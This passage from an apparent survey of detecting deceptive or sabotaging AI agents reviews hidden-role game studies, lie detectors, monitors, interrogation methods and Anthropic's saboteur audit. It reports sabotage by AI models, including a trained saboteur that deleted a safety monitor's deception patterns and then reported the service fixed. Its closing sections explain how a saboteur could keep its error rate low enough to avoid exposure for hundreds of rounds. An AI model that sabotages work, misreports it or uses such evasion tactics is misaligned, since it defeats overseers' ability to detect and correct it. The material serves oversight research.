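Someone who flagged statements by tossing a coin would have a precision of about 72%, so the players' judgement added about five points. Their recall was 57% and their false positive rate 44%, which is a weak ability to tell the two kinds of statement apart. Calling every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the players on these counts. (The paper's summary row gives slightly lower figures, which don't follow from the counts.)

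A more basic difficulty is that a deceptive statement in this game did not reliably indicate hostile intent. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, almost as high a share as the werewolves did, because they counted hedging and cautious omissions. A perfect detector of statements labelled deceptive would therefore have accused nearly everyone.

### Honest players with something to hide

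Players in *WOLF* suspected the Seer and the Doctor at least as much as the werewolves. On a scale from full trust to certainty of deception, average suspicion of villagers was 48%, of werewolves 53%, of the Seer 55% and of the Doctor 61%. The villagers most needed to find the werewolves, but by the end of the game their suspicion was 46% for the werewolves, 54% for the Seer and 52% for the Doctor. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won ten, and the rest had no declared winner.

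Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to what the honest roles require. The Seer often waits to collect more evidence before revealing what it knows, and until then its statements sound evasive. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57% before it revealed its findings and 49% afterwards. The Doctor usually cannot prove that it has protected anyone. Players suspected it more when its protection failed (62%) than when it succeeded (54%), although guessing wrong about whom the werewolves will attack is no sign of bad intent.

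Players with honest special roles also talk in a recognisable way. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, collected 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 language models. They trained a simple text classifier to tell the werewolf side from ordinary villagers, and it was right 88% of the time. When they trained it to tell honest special roles, such as the Seer, from ordinary villagers, it was right 90% of the time. Test statements could come from the same games as training statements, which probably inflates both figures. But a classifier can evidently score well by recognising that a player has a special role, whichever side the player is on.

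The same confusion could arise at work. An agent that handles passwords or personnel files has to keep some information from its colleagues and may answer their questions vaguely. An overseer that doesn't know about this duty sees only the vague answers. Telling the overseer about the duty would help, just as the Seer's announcement lowered the other players' suspicion. The overseer would still have to check the claim, since an agent could make it falsely, as werewolves sometimes do when they pretend to be the Seer.

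### Results with newer models

Cui and colleagues also compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, to reduce the effect of special roles. They showed one statement at a time to five language models, from the GPT-oss, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families, and asked which side the speaker was on. Each model first saw two labelled examples from each side. The models were right between 61% and 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, since equal numbers of statements came from each side.

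That result is modest, but untuned overseers had made no accusations after a single round of trivia. The difference may be partly due to the labelled examples, which showed the Werewolf judges that both answers were common. The judges also had more evidence to work with, since a werewolf has to talk and the trivia assistant only picked a number.

Cui and colleagues found that werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than other players, and fewer aggressive words. Their language also seemed more emotional, but that finding depended almost entirely on one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as when a werewolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Human raters who did not know the roles judged that werewolves explained themselves at excessive length and made more effort to appear trustworthy. The study does not establish which of these cues the five judges used.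 Nobody checked whether the statements were true, so none of the cues is a verified lie.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest recent models on Avalon, a related game in which teams go on quests and a hidden "evil" player on the team can make a quest fail. Each game had three good players and two evil ones. The overseer played as a good player and had to identify the two evil players among the other four by the end of the game.

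| Overseer | Games with both evil players named, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Guessing | about 4 |

All of these models beat guessing, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so by a wide margin. But its 72% comes from only 25 games, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%, and the order of the models is uncertain.

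In some respects, evil players were also easier to identify in these games than in real ones. Language models wrote the dialogue to carry out assigned tactics, such as a false accusation or a bold lie, and some evil players were scripted to be clumsy. Quest results also helped. In 85 of the full set of 250 games, a two-person quest failed with the overseer on the team, so its partner had to be evil. But quest results alone identified both evil players in only 12 of the 250, so most verdicts needed other evidence. Saad and colleagues credit the dialogue, though the votes may also have helped, because the program that generated them gave good and evil players different chances of opposing a team.

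### Saboteurs in a shared software project

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a hidden-role game that came closer to ordinary work. It took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents have their own computers, persistent memories and a shared group chat. Twelve agents developed a role-playing game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. A saboteur had to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the software without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect.

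Most saboteurs gave themselves away through what they wrote or added. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.5 added omelettes to the game and defended them, but did not persuade Gemini 3.1. The agents also wrote programs that scanned new code for a list of egg-related words, and they extended the list whenever a saboteur found a missing word. This approach depended on the agents knowing exactly what the sabotage would look like. Opus 4.6 got past the scanners by drawing the shape of an egg, which no word filter could detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded, and both models had learned from an earlier failed attempt.

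Judgements of behaviour were less reliable. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents wary of it. The next day DeepSeek-V3.2 decided that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of its scripts. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek. GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur. Tekofsky notes that clumsy work by the weaker models could look like deliberate sabotage to the stronger ones.

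This was a demonstration with a handful of saboteurs, so it cannot be used to estimate recall or a false positive rate. The agents knew that saboteurs were likely, which encourages suspicion. If the die had six sides, about two of the twelve agents would be saboteurs on an average day. But the agents were doing real software work with full access to the code, and they still convicted a colleague on imaginary evidence.

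### What carries over to other tasks

The benefit of a longer record is the easiest of these findings to apply elsewhere. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it directly on human games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, asking models to label each statement true, false or neutral, judged by what the speaker knew at the time. Without the earlier conversation, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on true or false statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on all statements rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, presumably because it answered "neutral" more often and most statements were neutral. On the same games, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest overall accuracy of 12 models, 76.4%, but did not correctly identify a single false statement. This preference for the noncommittal answer is similar to benign bias.

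Evidence about a speaker also accumulates, though slowly. Cui and colleagues scored each player by how often it used words from their set of emotional words. The score ranked a random werewolf above a random villager 56% of the time after one turn of speech and 64% of the time after three. Not every player survived to speak three times, so the two figures describe slightly different groups. In *WOLF*, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. The same passage also gives a figure near 45% for the Doctor, which conflicts with the 61% elsewhere in the paper.

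Overseers in these games also rely on other players' suspicions, which may not be available on other tasks. When GPT-4-Turbo explained one of its Mafia verdicts, it first cited the many votes against a player named Ronny, who was a bystander. In *WOLF* and the AI Village, the judges took part in the conversation, so one agent's accusation could spread to the whole group. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that repeating others' claims can help or mislead a group. Villagers trained on Werewolf repeated their Seer's speech word for word and voted out a werewolf. In Chameleon, a game of one-word clues on which the model had not trained, the hidden impostor repeated an honest player's accusation and the group voted out an innocent player.

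An agent that works alone has no teammates to accuse it, so an overseer that has learned to follow accusations would have little evidence to judge it by.

Knowledge of how the game is usually played is even harder to replace. GPT-4-Turbo justified its suspicions by calling a player's conduct typical of mafia, but it described bystanders' conduct the same way. It also counted one player's attack on River, a real mafia member, as evidence that the two were partners, although mafia rarely vote against each other. Some experimenters supply this knowledge in the prompt. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a variant of *WOLF*, instructs villagers to look for inconsistencies and deflections, but no such guidance exists for most jobs.

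Training can teach a model the patterns of one version of a game without preparing it for another. The best trained Qwen3-8B from *AVCORP* named both evil players in 72% of the scripted Avalon games but in only 35% of 20 games between people. On those 20 games, the untrained model scored 20% with the same prompt, and guessing among five candidates would give 10%. Training therefore still helped somewhat in the games between people, but much of the skill did not transfer from the scripted games, even though both sets were Avalon.

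Models can find deceivers in a game they have never read about, provided they know its rules. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a card game for this purpose, with settings that range from a fantasy quest to a hospital. Five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or sabotage, and later try to identify the saboteurs. A correct accusation earns more points when there are fewer saboteurs, and a false one loses points. Under this scoring, a player with no information about the others cannot average more than 1 point. All 12 models averaged above 1, with the best near 1.7, so they were getting some information from the play and the discussion. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the most accurate accuser.

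Olson and colleagues removed the strategy guides from these models' prompts but kept the complete rules, including which cards help the team and which harm it, so the prompts still defined sabotage. They also found that models that were better at accusing tended to be better at sabotage. An organisation that upgrades its overseer may therefore face more capable saboteurs if its other agents run on equally capable models.

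## What knowledge of the task adds and what can replace it

The overseers in hidden-role games knew the rules, but they had to guess what each player stood to gain from a particular move. For some games, such as Diplomacy, software can estimate this. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets, and the first to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously, and they are free to break their promises.

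Meta trained an agent called CICERO to play Diplomacy at a human level. CICERO has a value function that estimates how well a given player will do, given a position and every player's next orders. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this function to look for offers that sound too good to be true.

### Pricing an offer in Diplomacy

Their detector, CTRL-D, works on messages in which one player asks another for specific orders. It first translates the message into two formal lists: the orders that the sender j wants from the recipient i, written âᵢ, and the orders that the sender promises in return, âⱼ. The orders that the two players would otherwise give are aᵢ and aⱼ. With u for the value function, the detector then calculates three quantities:

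- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), the recipient's apparent gain from agreeing, if the sender keeps the promise;
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), the recipient's loss from agreeing, if the sender breaks the promise;
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), the gain to a sender who breaks the promise after the recipient has agreed.

In one real message, Austria called Germany "ripe for the taking" and offered to support the recipient's move into Kiel, in exchange for support into Bulgaria. Austria never gave the promised support. The following values are invented to show the arithmetic, with higher numbers for better prospects:

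| Recipient | Austria | Value to recipient | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | keeps the promise | 0.30 | not needed |
| follows its own plan | keeps the promise | 0.22 | not needed |
| agrees | breaks the promise | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| follows its own plan | breaks the promise | not needed | 0.18 |

Bait is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, so the offer looks attractive to the recipient. Switch is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, so the recipient would be hurt if Austria cheated. Edge is 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07, so Austria would profit from cheating a recipient who believed the offer.

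Positive values are only weak evidence of a lie, because most promises worth having would hurt the recipient if the sender broke them. The three quantities also leave out what Austria would get by keeping its word. If that were worth 0.28, Austria would do better by being honest than by cheating, but Bait, Switch and Edge would be the same. They can therefore identify an opportunity for a profitable lie without establishing that the sender intends to take it.

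CTRL-D therefore uses a small neural network to combine the three values with a numerical encoding of the message's wording, produced by BERT, an older language model. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained this network on about 1,850 messages from an existing collection of 12 games in which players had marked their own lies.

### A precise detector that misses most lies

They then tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from the collection, 80 of which were lies. For comparison, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, two different prompts. One asked directly whether the sender was being deceptive. The other asked the model to compare the sender's messages with the orders that CICERO expected from that player. With this second prompt, a message counted as a lie if at least half of the orders did not match.

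| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D, with proposals transcribed by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| An earlier network trained on the messages and the players' relative strength | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly. With so few flags, its true precision could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The only false alarm was a promise from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word, and the three values can't settle cases like this.

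The detector missed 61 lies, or three in four. Of these, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into orders, so it had nothing to evaluate. These 41 included other kinds of deception, such as false excuses and feigned friendship. Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, which raised the number of detected lies from 19 to 24. They wanted to maximise recall, so that players would get a warning whenever an offer might be deceptive, but the detector gives few warnings, most of which are correct.

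Precision was lower in a second test, on games between people and CICERO. Nobody had marked the lies in those games, so reviewers compared each flagged promise with the sender's final orders. They confirmed 73% of CTRL-D's flags and 28% of those from the order-comparison prompt. This check can't detect lies about anything but orders, and it can't measure recall, because the reviewers looked only at flagged messages.

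### Why the prompted model did so badly

When Wongkamjan and colleagues asked Llama directly, it flagged 55% of the lies and about 45% of the true messages. A flag was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a true message, and it raised the probability of a lie from 8% to 9.5%.

This happened even though the prompt contained the position on the board, the earlier messages between the two players and the orders that CICERO expected from the sender. The model often misused the expected orders. In one case, France truthfully described a supporting move. The model misread CICERO's prediction that a French army would stay in Munich as a prediction of an attack on Germany, and accused France of contradicting itself. Even when the model read the predictions correctly, a difference between them and the message was poor evidence of deception, because a Diplomacy player usually has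 several reasonable orders available.

The comparison doesn't show how much of CTRL-D's advantage comes from the value function, because CTRL-D was also trained on labelled lies and Llama apparently was not. (The paper's introduction calls Llama fine-tuned, but the methods describe only prompts.) Testing a version of CTRL-D that reads the text without the three values would have isolated their contribution, but the published results include no such test. The nearest substitute is the earlier network, which was trained on lies from the same games without a value function. Its much lower precision suggests that the values help, though the two networks differ in other ways.

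An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is also a poor guide to what current models can do. A larger one might interpret the predicted orders correctly and perhaps estimate for itself who would profit from an offer. The study supports the narrower conclusion that giving an overseer facts about the task helps only if the overseer can work out what they imply about the agent's incentives.

The answer key in the trivia game is a simple counterpart to CICERO's value function, since an overseer can use it to work out how much each of the assistant's choices hurts the team. Most jobs have neither an answer key nor a value function, so someone would have to train an expert system for each new task. If such a system existed, the organisation might prefer to use it in place of the assistant.

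### Other evidence

Researchers have tried to detect bad agents using several kinds of evidence that can be used without knowing the right answer at the time of judgement. Some methods rely on observation alone, while others involve questioning or testing the agent.

| Evidence | What the detector needs | Does it go beyond passive watching? |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from normal team behaviour | The agents' messages, and past runs without attacks | No |
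| Signs of confusion before an action | The probabilities behind the agent's words, and past runs with known outcomes | No, but it uses more than the behavioural trace |
| The wording of a reply | Labelled lies and honest replies | No |
| Answers to follow-up questions | A live agent that will answer | Yes |
| Behaviour in staged situations | Control over the agent's tasks | Yes |

Other detectors read the agents' internal activations rather than their behaviour, so they require access to the model itself.

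### Departure from normal team behaviour

The first of these methods, from *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to task-agnostic detection. It trains a detector for teams of language-model agents using only records of teams that nobody had attacked. The detector needs no answer key and no description of a saboteur's strategy.

BlindGuard is a small neural network, not a language model that reasons about motives. It converts each agent's latest message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning. It then adds the average vector of the agents that communicate directly with that agent and the average vector of the whole team. Because the training data contain no attackers, Miao and colleagues simulate them by adding random noise to some honest agents' vectors. Training then pulls the representations of honest agents together and pushes the noisy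 ones away.

In use, an agent's suspicion score is

s(i) = −(1/N) × Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the network's representation of agent i, sim measures how similar two representations are, and N is the number of agents. The less an agent resembles the rest of the team, the higher its score. The system cuts the three highest scorers off from the others.

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They planted malicious instructions in some agents' prompts, corrupted the memories of others and fed others false tool results. BlindGuard gave a compromised agent a higher suspicion score than an honest one between 60% and 94% of the time, depending on the attack and on which agents could communicate with each other. Guessing would give 50%. When a central agent relayed all messages, BlindGuard reduced the success rate of one prompt attack from 50% to 22%. A detector trained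 on labelled attacks reduced it to 19%.

The rival method lost its advantage when the attack changed. After training on prompt attacks, it ranked agents with corrupted memories correctly 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. Knowledge of one saboteur's methods can therefore make it harder to detect another who uses different methods.

BlindGuard did worst on maths problems, perhaps because a wrong calculation uses much the same words as a right one. It also benefited from being given the number of compromised agents, which was three in every run, and it always flagged exactly three. In a team with no compromised agents, the same rule would cut off three honest ones.

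BlindGuard did worse in later tests without this help. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) disguised the malicious instructions in the style and format of ordinary ones, and varied the share of compromised agents from none to 40%. BlindGuard caught 59% to 63% of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 30% to 35% of the honest ones. When agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, it caught 37% to 42% and wrongly flagged 52% to 56%, so an honest agent was more likely to be flagged than a compromised one. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing detector, but their attacks are closer to what a careful saboteur would do.

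The score also doesn't show why an agent differs from its team. If seven agents make the same mistake and an eighth corrects them, the eighth looks the most suspicious. A saboteur that agrees with a mistaken teammate, as the trivia assistant did, may hardly stand out.

### Signs that an agent is about to err

An agent's uncertainty can reveal a problem before the agent acts. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) monitored teams of agents in a detective game. In one version, the first agent knows what the culprit looks like, and the second has descriptions of ten suspects. They have to exchange information until the first agent can accuse someone.

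A language model produces each word by assigning probabilities to the possible next words. The monitor looks at those probabilities wherever the agent names a suspect, and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The entropy is about 0.13 if the agent gives 97% to one suspect and 3% to another, and about 1.08 if it gives three suspects 40%, 35% and 25%. A simple classifier estimates the team's chance of success from the highest entropy in the turn, related statistics and the number of turns played. If the estimate is too low, the monitor restarts the conversation.

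When each agent's monitor could restart the conversation once, teams found the culprit 6 to 11 percentage points more often, depending on the language model. The restarts alone don't explain this gain, because it depended on how good the monitor was. For teams running on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, the success rate was 59.8% without a monitor, 62.0% with the worst monitor that Barbi and colleagues had trained and 70.1% with the best. Allowing a second restart raised it to 72.2%. But the average game grew from about 24 turns to 32 with one restart and 42 with two.

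Barbi and colleagues also tried a fishing simulation, in which agents share a stock of fish and lose it if they catch too many. With a different Qwen model, the stock survived in 35% of games without a monitor and 55% with one. The difference is four games in 20 and could easily be due to chance.

None of the agents called "rogue" was hostile. Of 50 cases where the monitor intervened, the agent had shared false information in 48%, kept asking about the same suspect in 16%, lost track of its role in 8% and forgotten something it had learned in 4%. The remaining 24% had no visible problem and may have been false alarms.

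A saboteur that has decided to name the wrong suspect may be certain about which answer to give, so low entropy is not a sign of honesty. Measuring entropy might still help an overseer judge how likely it is that a wrong answer was an honest mistake. That explanation is more plausible if the agent was wavering between two answers. A confident wrong answer is harder to interpret, since models also make honest mistakes with great confidence.

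Barbi and colleagues' monitor needs information that an ordinary trace doesn't contain. The agent's provider has to disclose the word probabilities, and the monitor has to train on games with known outcomes (210 in this case). Someone therefore has to know the right answers for the training games, though the monitor doesn't need the answer during a new game.

### Lies that the transcript cannot settle

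An overseer without access to an agent's probabilities has only the agent's words to go on. In one case that Goyal, Cen and Ho studied, a user says that he wants to cause harm and asks a model for information, and the model replies that it doesn't know. Even a reader who knows every relevant fact about the subject couldn't tell from the conversation whether the model is lying, because that depends on what the model knows.

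Liars' Bench is a collection of lies and honest replies from language models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that existing detectors consistently fail on some types of lie in the collection, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone.

They trained their own detectors on the simplest type. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Someone with the answer key could therefore catch these lies by looking for wrong answers.

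The detectors were small neural networks that had no answer key and saw only the question and the text of the reply. They rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply 78% of the time for Mistral's model and 91% for Google's Gemma, where guessing would score 50%. These figures overstate the detectors' performance because each comes from the best of 64 training runs, chosen by its score on the test data. Giving the detectors access to one layer of the model's internal activations improved the results considerably.

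But the detectors had mostly learned things specific to this type of lie. With the most training data and full access to the model's internals, they ranked 99% of pairs correctly for the type they had trained on and only 67% for new types. In one of the new types, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On these cases, the detectors did no better than chance for two of the models, and more training examples tended to make the detectors worse.

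Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. A model that lies for some other reason has no such instruction. An overseer trained on one kind of saboteur may have the same problem, even if it can see far more than the saboteur's behaviour.

Liars' Bench identifies lies told under pressure by comparing them with the model's answers without pressure. An overseer that can only watch the model may never see how it answers without pressure, but one that can question the model can ask for that answer.

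### Questioning the suspect

In an early method of this kind, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (*How to Catch an AI Liar*, 2023) asked a model they suspected of lying a fixed set of follow-up questions. The questions were unrelated to the suspected lie, so the method did not depend on knowing whether the original statement was true.

A more recent approach is to question agents about what they are doing. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a moderator called Bot-Mod for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. An agent there may write a harmless-looking post to advertise a product or to trick other agents into revealing passwords. Bot-Mod first uses the post to estimate the probability of each of five intents: honest participation, disguised advertising, pushing a political agenda, extracting information, and spam. It then asks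 the agent up to three standard questions.

A moderator could simply read the answers and judge whether they sound honest, but a deceptive agent will try to make them sound honest. Bot-Mod instead estimates how probable the answer would be under each intent. It instructs a language model to play an agent with that intent, and measures the probability that this model would assign to the suspect's exact words:

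ℓ(t) = Σⱼ ln P(word j | intent t, the post, the question, the earlier words)

This is the numerator or denominator of a likelihood ratio, calculated from text. The probabilities come from the moderator's own model, so Bot-Mod needs no access to the suspect's internals.

Some intents make almost any answer look more probable, so Bot-Mod corrects each raw score by subtracting the average score for answers to the same question under the same intent. Suppose an answer averages −2.0 per word under "disguised advertising", where −2.3 is usual, and −2.2 under "honest participation", where −2.1 is usual. The answer fits advertising better than most answers do and honest participation slightly worse, so the probability of advertising rises. Bot-Mod stops asking questions once the probabilities have settled on one intent.

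Al-Lawati and colleagues measured the results with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Bot-Mod's combined F1 was 0.74 on agents like those in its training data and 0.68 on less familiar ones, 22% and 14% above the best alternative. It did significantly better with the questions than with the post alone. It also beat a language model that read the answers to the same questions and gave a verdict, which suggests that how Bot-Mod weighs the answers matters as well as the questions.

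Bot-Mod requires a list of the intents an agent might have, which is knowledge of the saboteur's likely strategy, but it doesn't require information about whether anything in the post is true. If an agent's intent isn't on the list, Bot-Mod assigns the closest one that is. The list has no entry for an honest but incompetent agent. To separate sabotage from incompetence, someone would have to add that entry and find questions that the two kinds of agent answer differently.

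In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also tried questioning, in their case inside teams that work on a shared task. They designed saboteurs that stay polite, fluent and in role. One argues persistently for a defensible but inferior solution, another steers the team towards a slightly different problem, and a third presents invented facts as common knowledge. The fourth insists on needless checks, so the team does much more work but still reaches the right answer, and an overseer that only counted wrong answers would miss the sabotage.

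Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, monitors how agents influence one another and gives them increasingly pointed questionnaires. These draw on a psychological model of personality and on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. Xie and colleagues report high accuracy against all the attacks they tried, but Bot-Mod outperformed AgentXposed when Al-Lawati and colleagues compared the two on Moltbook-style agents. Interrogation may also lead honest agents to accept false accusations. In the AI Village, GPT-5 apologised for sabotage it hadn't committed.

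### Staging situations for the suspect

An auditor who controls an agent's tasks can create opportunities for sabotage and observe what the agent does, rather than rely on what it says. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this approach at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. A researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

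He had help from Petri, a program that uses a language model to put other models into invented situations. It produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, scored them for various kinds of bad behaviour and wrote a report on each model. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur deleted the patterns the monitor used to recognise deception, then reported that the service was fixed.

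The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few cases.

Petri's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. Petri lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one verdict. If 1% of conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, for example, the average is 2.08. The harmless models also behaved badly at times, which made such a small difference impossible to see. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues add that Petri would have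 succeeded by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Claude models.

The auditor had much more than a behavioural trace. He could read some of the models' private reasoning, where one of them mentioned a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. He also understood the work well enough to see that emptying a list of patterns is not a reasonable way to fix a memory problem. Treutlein and colleagues think the audit would probably have succeeded without the private reasoning, because every saboteur also did something blatant.

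The main limit of the experiment, as its title indicates, is that none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide its behaviour from an audit or to behave well when it noticed a test. A saboteur that made its work only slightly worse, in ways that look like honest mistakes, might not be detectable from any single conversation. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would then have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks, which they have not seen their automated auditors do effectively. That comparison requires a way to tell good work from bad and an estimate of how well an honest model would have done.

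## Where honest and hostile behaviour look the same

An auditor who can tell good work from bad and knows how often honest models err may still be unable to catch a saboteur whose record looks just like an honest agent's. This limit is mathematical and applies to every overseer, however capable.

### The limit on any overseer

Let P(x) be the probability that an honest agent leaves the trace x, and Q(x) the probability that a hostile agent leaves it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

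TV = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if both kinds of agent leave every trace equally often, and 1 if no trace could come from both. It limits the performance of any overseer:

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

Any rule for flagging agents amounts to a list of suspicious traces. Its recall is the probability that a hostile agent produces a trace on the list, and its false positive rate is the probability that an honest agent does. The gap between the two is largest when the list contains exactly the traces that are more likely from a hostile agent than from an honest one. That maximum gap is the total variation distance (TV) between the two agents' trace distributions. In a test where half the agents are hostile, the best possible accuracy is therefore ½ × (1 + TV).

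The total variation distance (TV) between honest and hostile traces is the most by which an overseer's recall can exceed its false positive rate. If TV is 0, the two rates are equal. An overseer that flags 30% of saboteurs then also flags 30% of honest agents, so a flag leaves the odds of hostility unchanged. A more capable overseer can get closer to the limit set by TV, but raising that limit requires a more informative trace.

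For example, suppose a quarter of a team's trivia questions, scattered at random, are worth ten points each and the rest are worth one. An honest assistant with 75% accuracy errs equally often on both kinds of question and loses about 25% of the points. A saboteur that gets every ten-point question wrong and every other question right also has 75% accuracy, but loses 77% of the points. The two assistants look the same in a trace that lists only right and wrong answers, but the saboteur soon stands out if the trace also lists what each question was worth.

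A saboteur whose recorded behaviour is identical to that of honest agents, including any harm, has so far done no more recorded damage than they have. The remaining danger is harm that the trace doesn't record and harm that the agent does later.

### How many rounds it takes to expose a saboteur

If the two distributions differ even slightly, evidence accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose the trace shows only whether each answer was right, and rounds are independent. An honest agent errs at rate p and a hostile one at rate q. The average evidence from one round of a hostile agent's play is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

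D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is how much a hostile agent's round raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio on average, the same running total that Wald's sequential test uses. Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, says that for any fixed miss rate, the lowest achievable false alarm rate after n rounds shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). A 1% false alarm rate therefore takes about

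n ≈ ln(100) / D

rounds. With an honest error rate of 25%, as in the trivia game, the calculation for two saboteurs is:

- Wrong 69% of the time: D = 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.25) + 0.31 × ln(0.31/0.75) ≈ 0.427, so n ≈ 4.605 / 0.427 ≈ 11 rounds.
- Wrong 30% of the time: D = 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.75) ≈ 0.0064, so n ≈ 4.605 / 0.0064 ≈ 720 rounds.

By the time of its exposure, the saboteur that errs 30% of the time has made about 36 more errors than an honest agent would have (5% of 720). The same formula covers other error rates:

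| Saboteur's error rate | Largest possible gap between recall and false positive rate after one round | Rounds to exposure | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 44 points | 11 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 points | 85 | 13 |
| 30% | 5 points | 720 | 36 |
| 26% | 1 point | 17,400 | 174 |

These times are typical, not guaranteed. A rule that counted errors over exactly 11 or 720 rounds, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%, would catch about three in four of the corresponding saboteurs, and catching more would take longer.

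A careful saboteur does more total damage before it is exposed, but takes much longer to do it. When its error rate is only slightly above the honest rate, halving the gap roughly quadruples the time to exposure and doubles the total number of extra errors. A saboteur that wants to last 1,000 rounds can add only about 42 errors to the 250 that an honest agent would make. Over 10,000 rounds, it can add about 130 errors to the honest agent's 2,500. So if someone checks every answer and knows the honest error rate, watching behaviour can limit the rate of repeated harm.

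It gives no such limit for a single decisive act. Suppose an agent does honest work for 5,000 rounds and then deletes a company's only backup. Until the deletion, its trace has the same distribution as an honest agent's, so an overseer learns no more from watching thousands of rounds than from watching one. The deletion may be obvious afterwards, but that is too late to prevent the harm.

Even after an agent does something harmful, its intent may be unclear. If its only harmful act is a wrong answer of a kind that honest agents give 25% of the time, a saboteur is at most four times as likely as an honest agent to give that answer (1 / 0.25). Seeing it would therefore raise a 2% suspicion of sabotage to at most about 7.5%. To prevent such harm, the owner has to restrict what the agent can do alone or learn about the agent in some other way, for example by questioning it.

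Agents may also adapt their behaviour to the overseer, which the trivia study did not test.

### When intent leaves no mark on the wording

The distributions of honest and hostile behaviour are easy to write down for a count of errors, but nobody knows them for conversation or written reports. There, researchers can only try detectors. Each detector's recall minus its false positive rate gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions. A failed detector doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better one might succeed.

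Velutharambath and colleagues ran such a test on texts written by people, and tried to separate the writers' intent from the truth of what they wrote. They began with 30 statements on which people's beliefs vary, many of them about common misconceptions. They then collected three sets of short arguments, each time promising a bonus for convincing ones:

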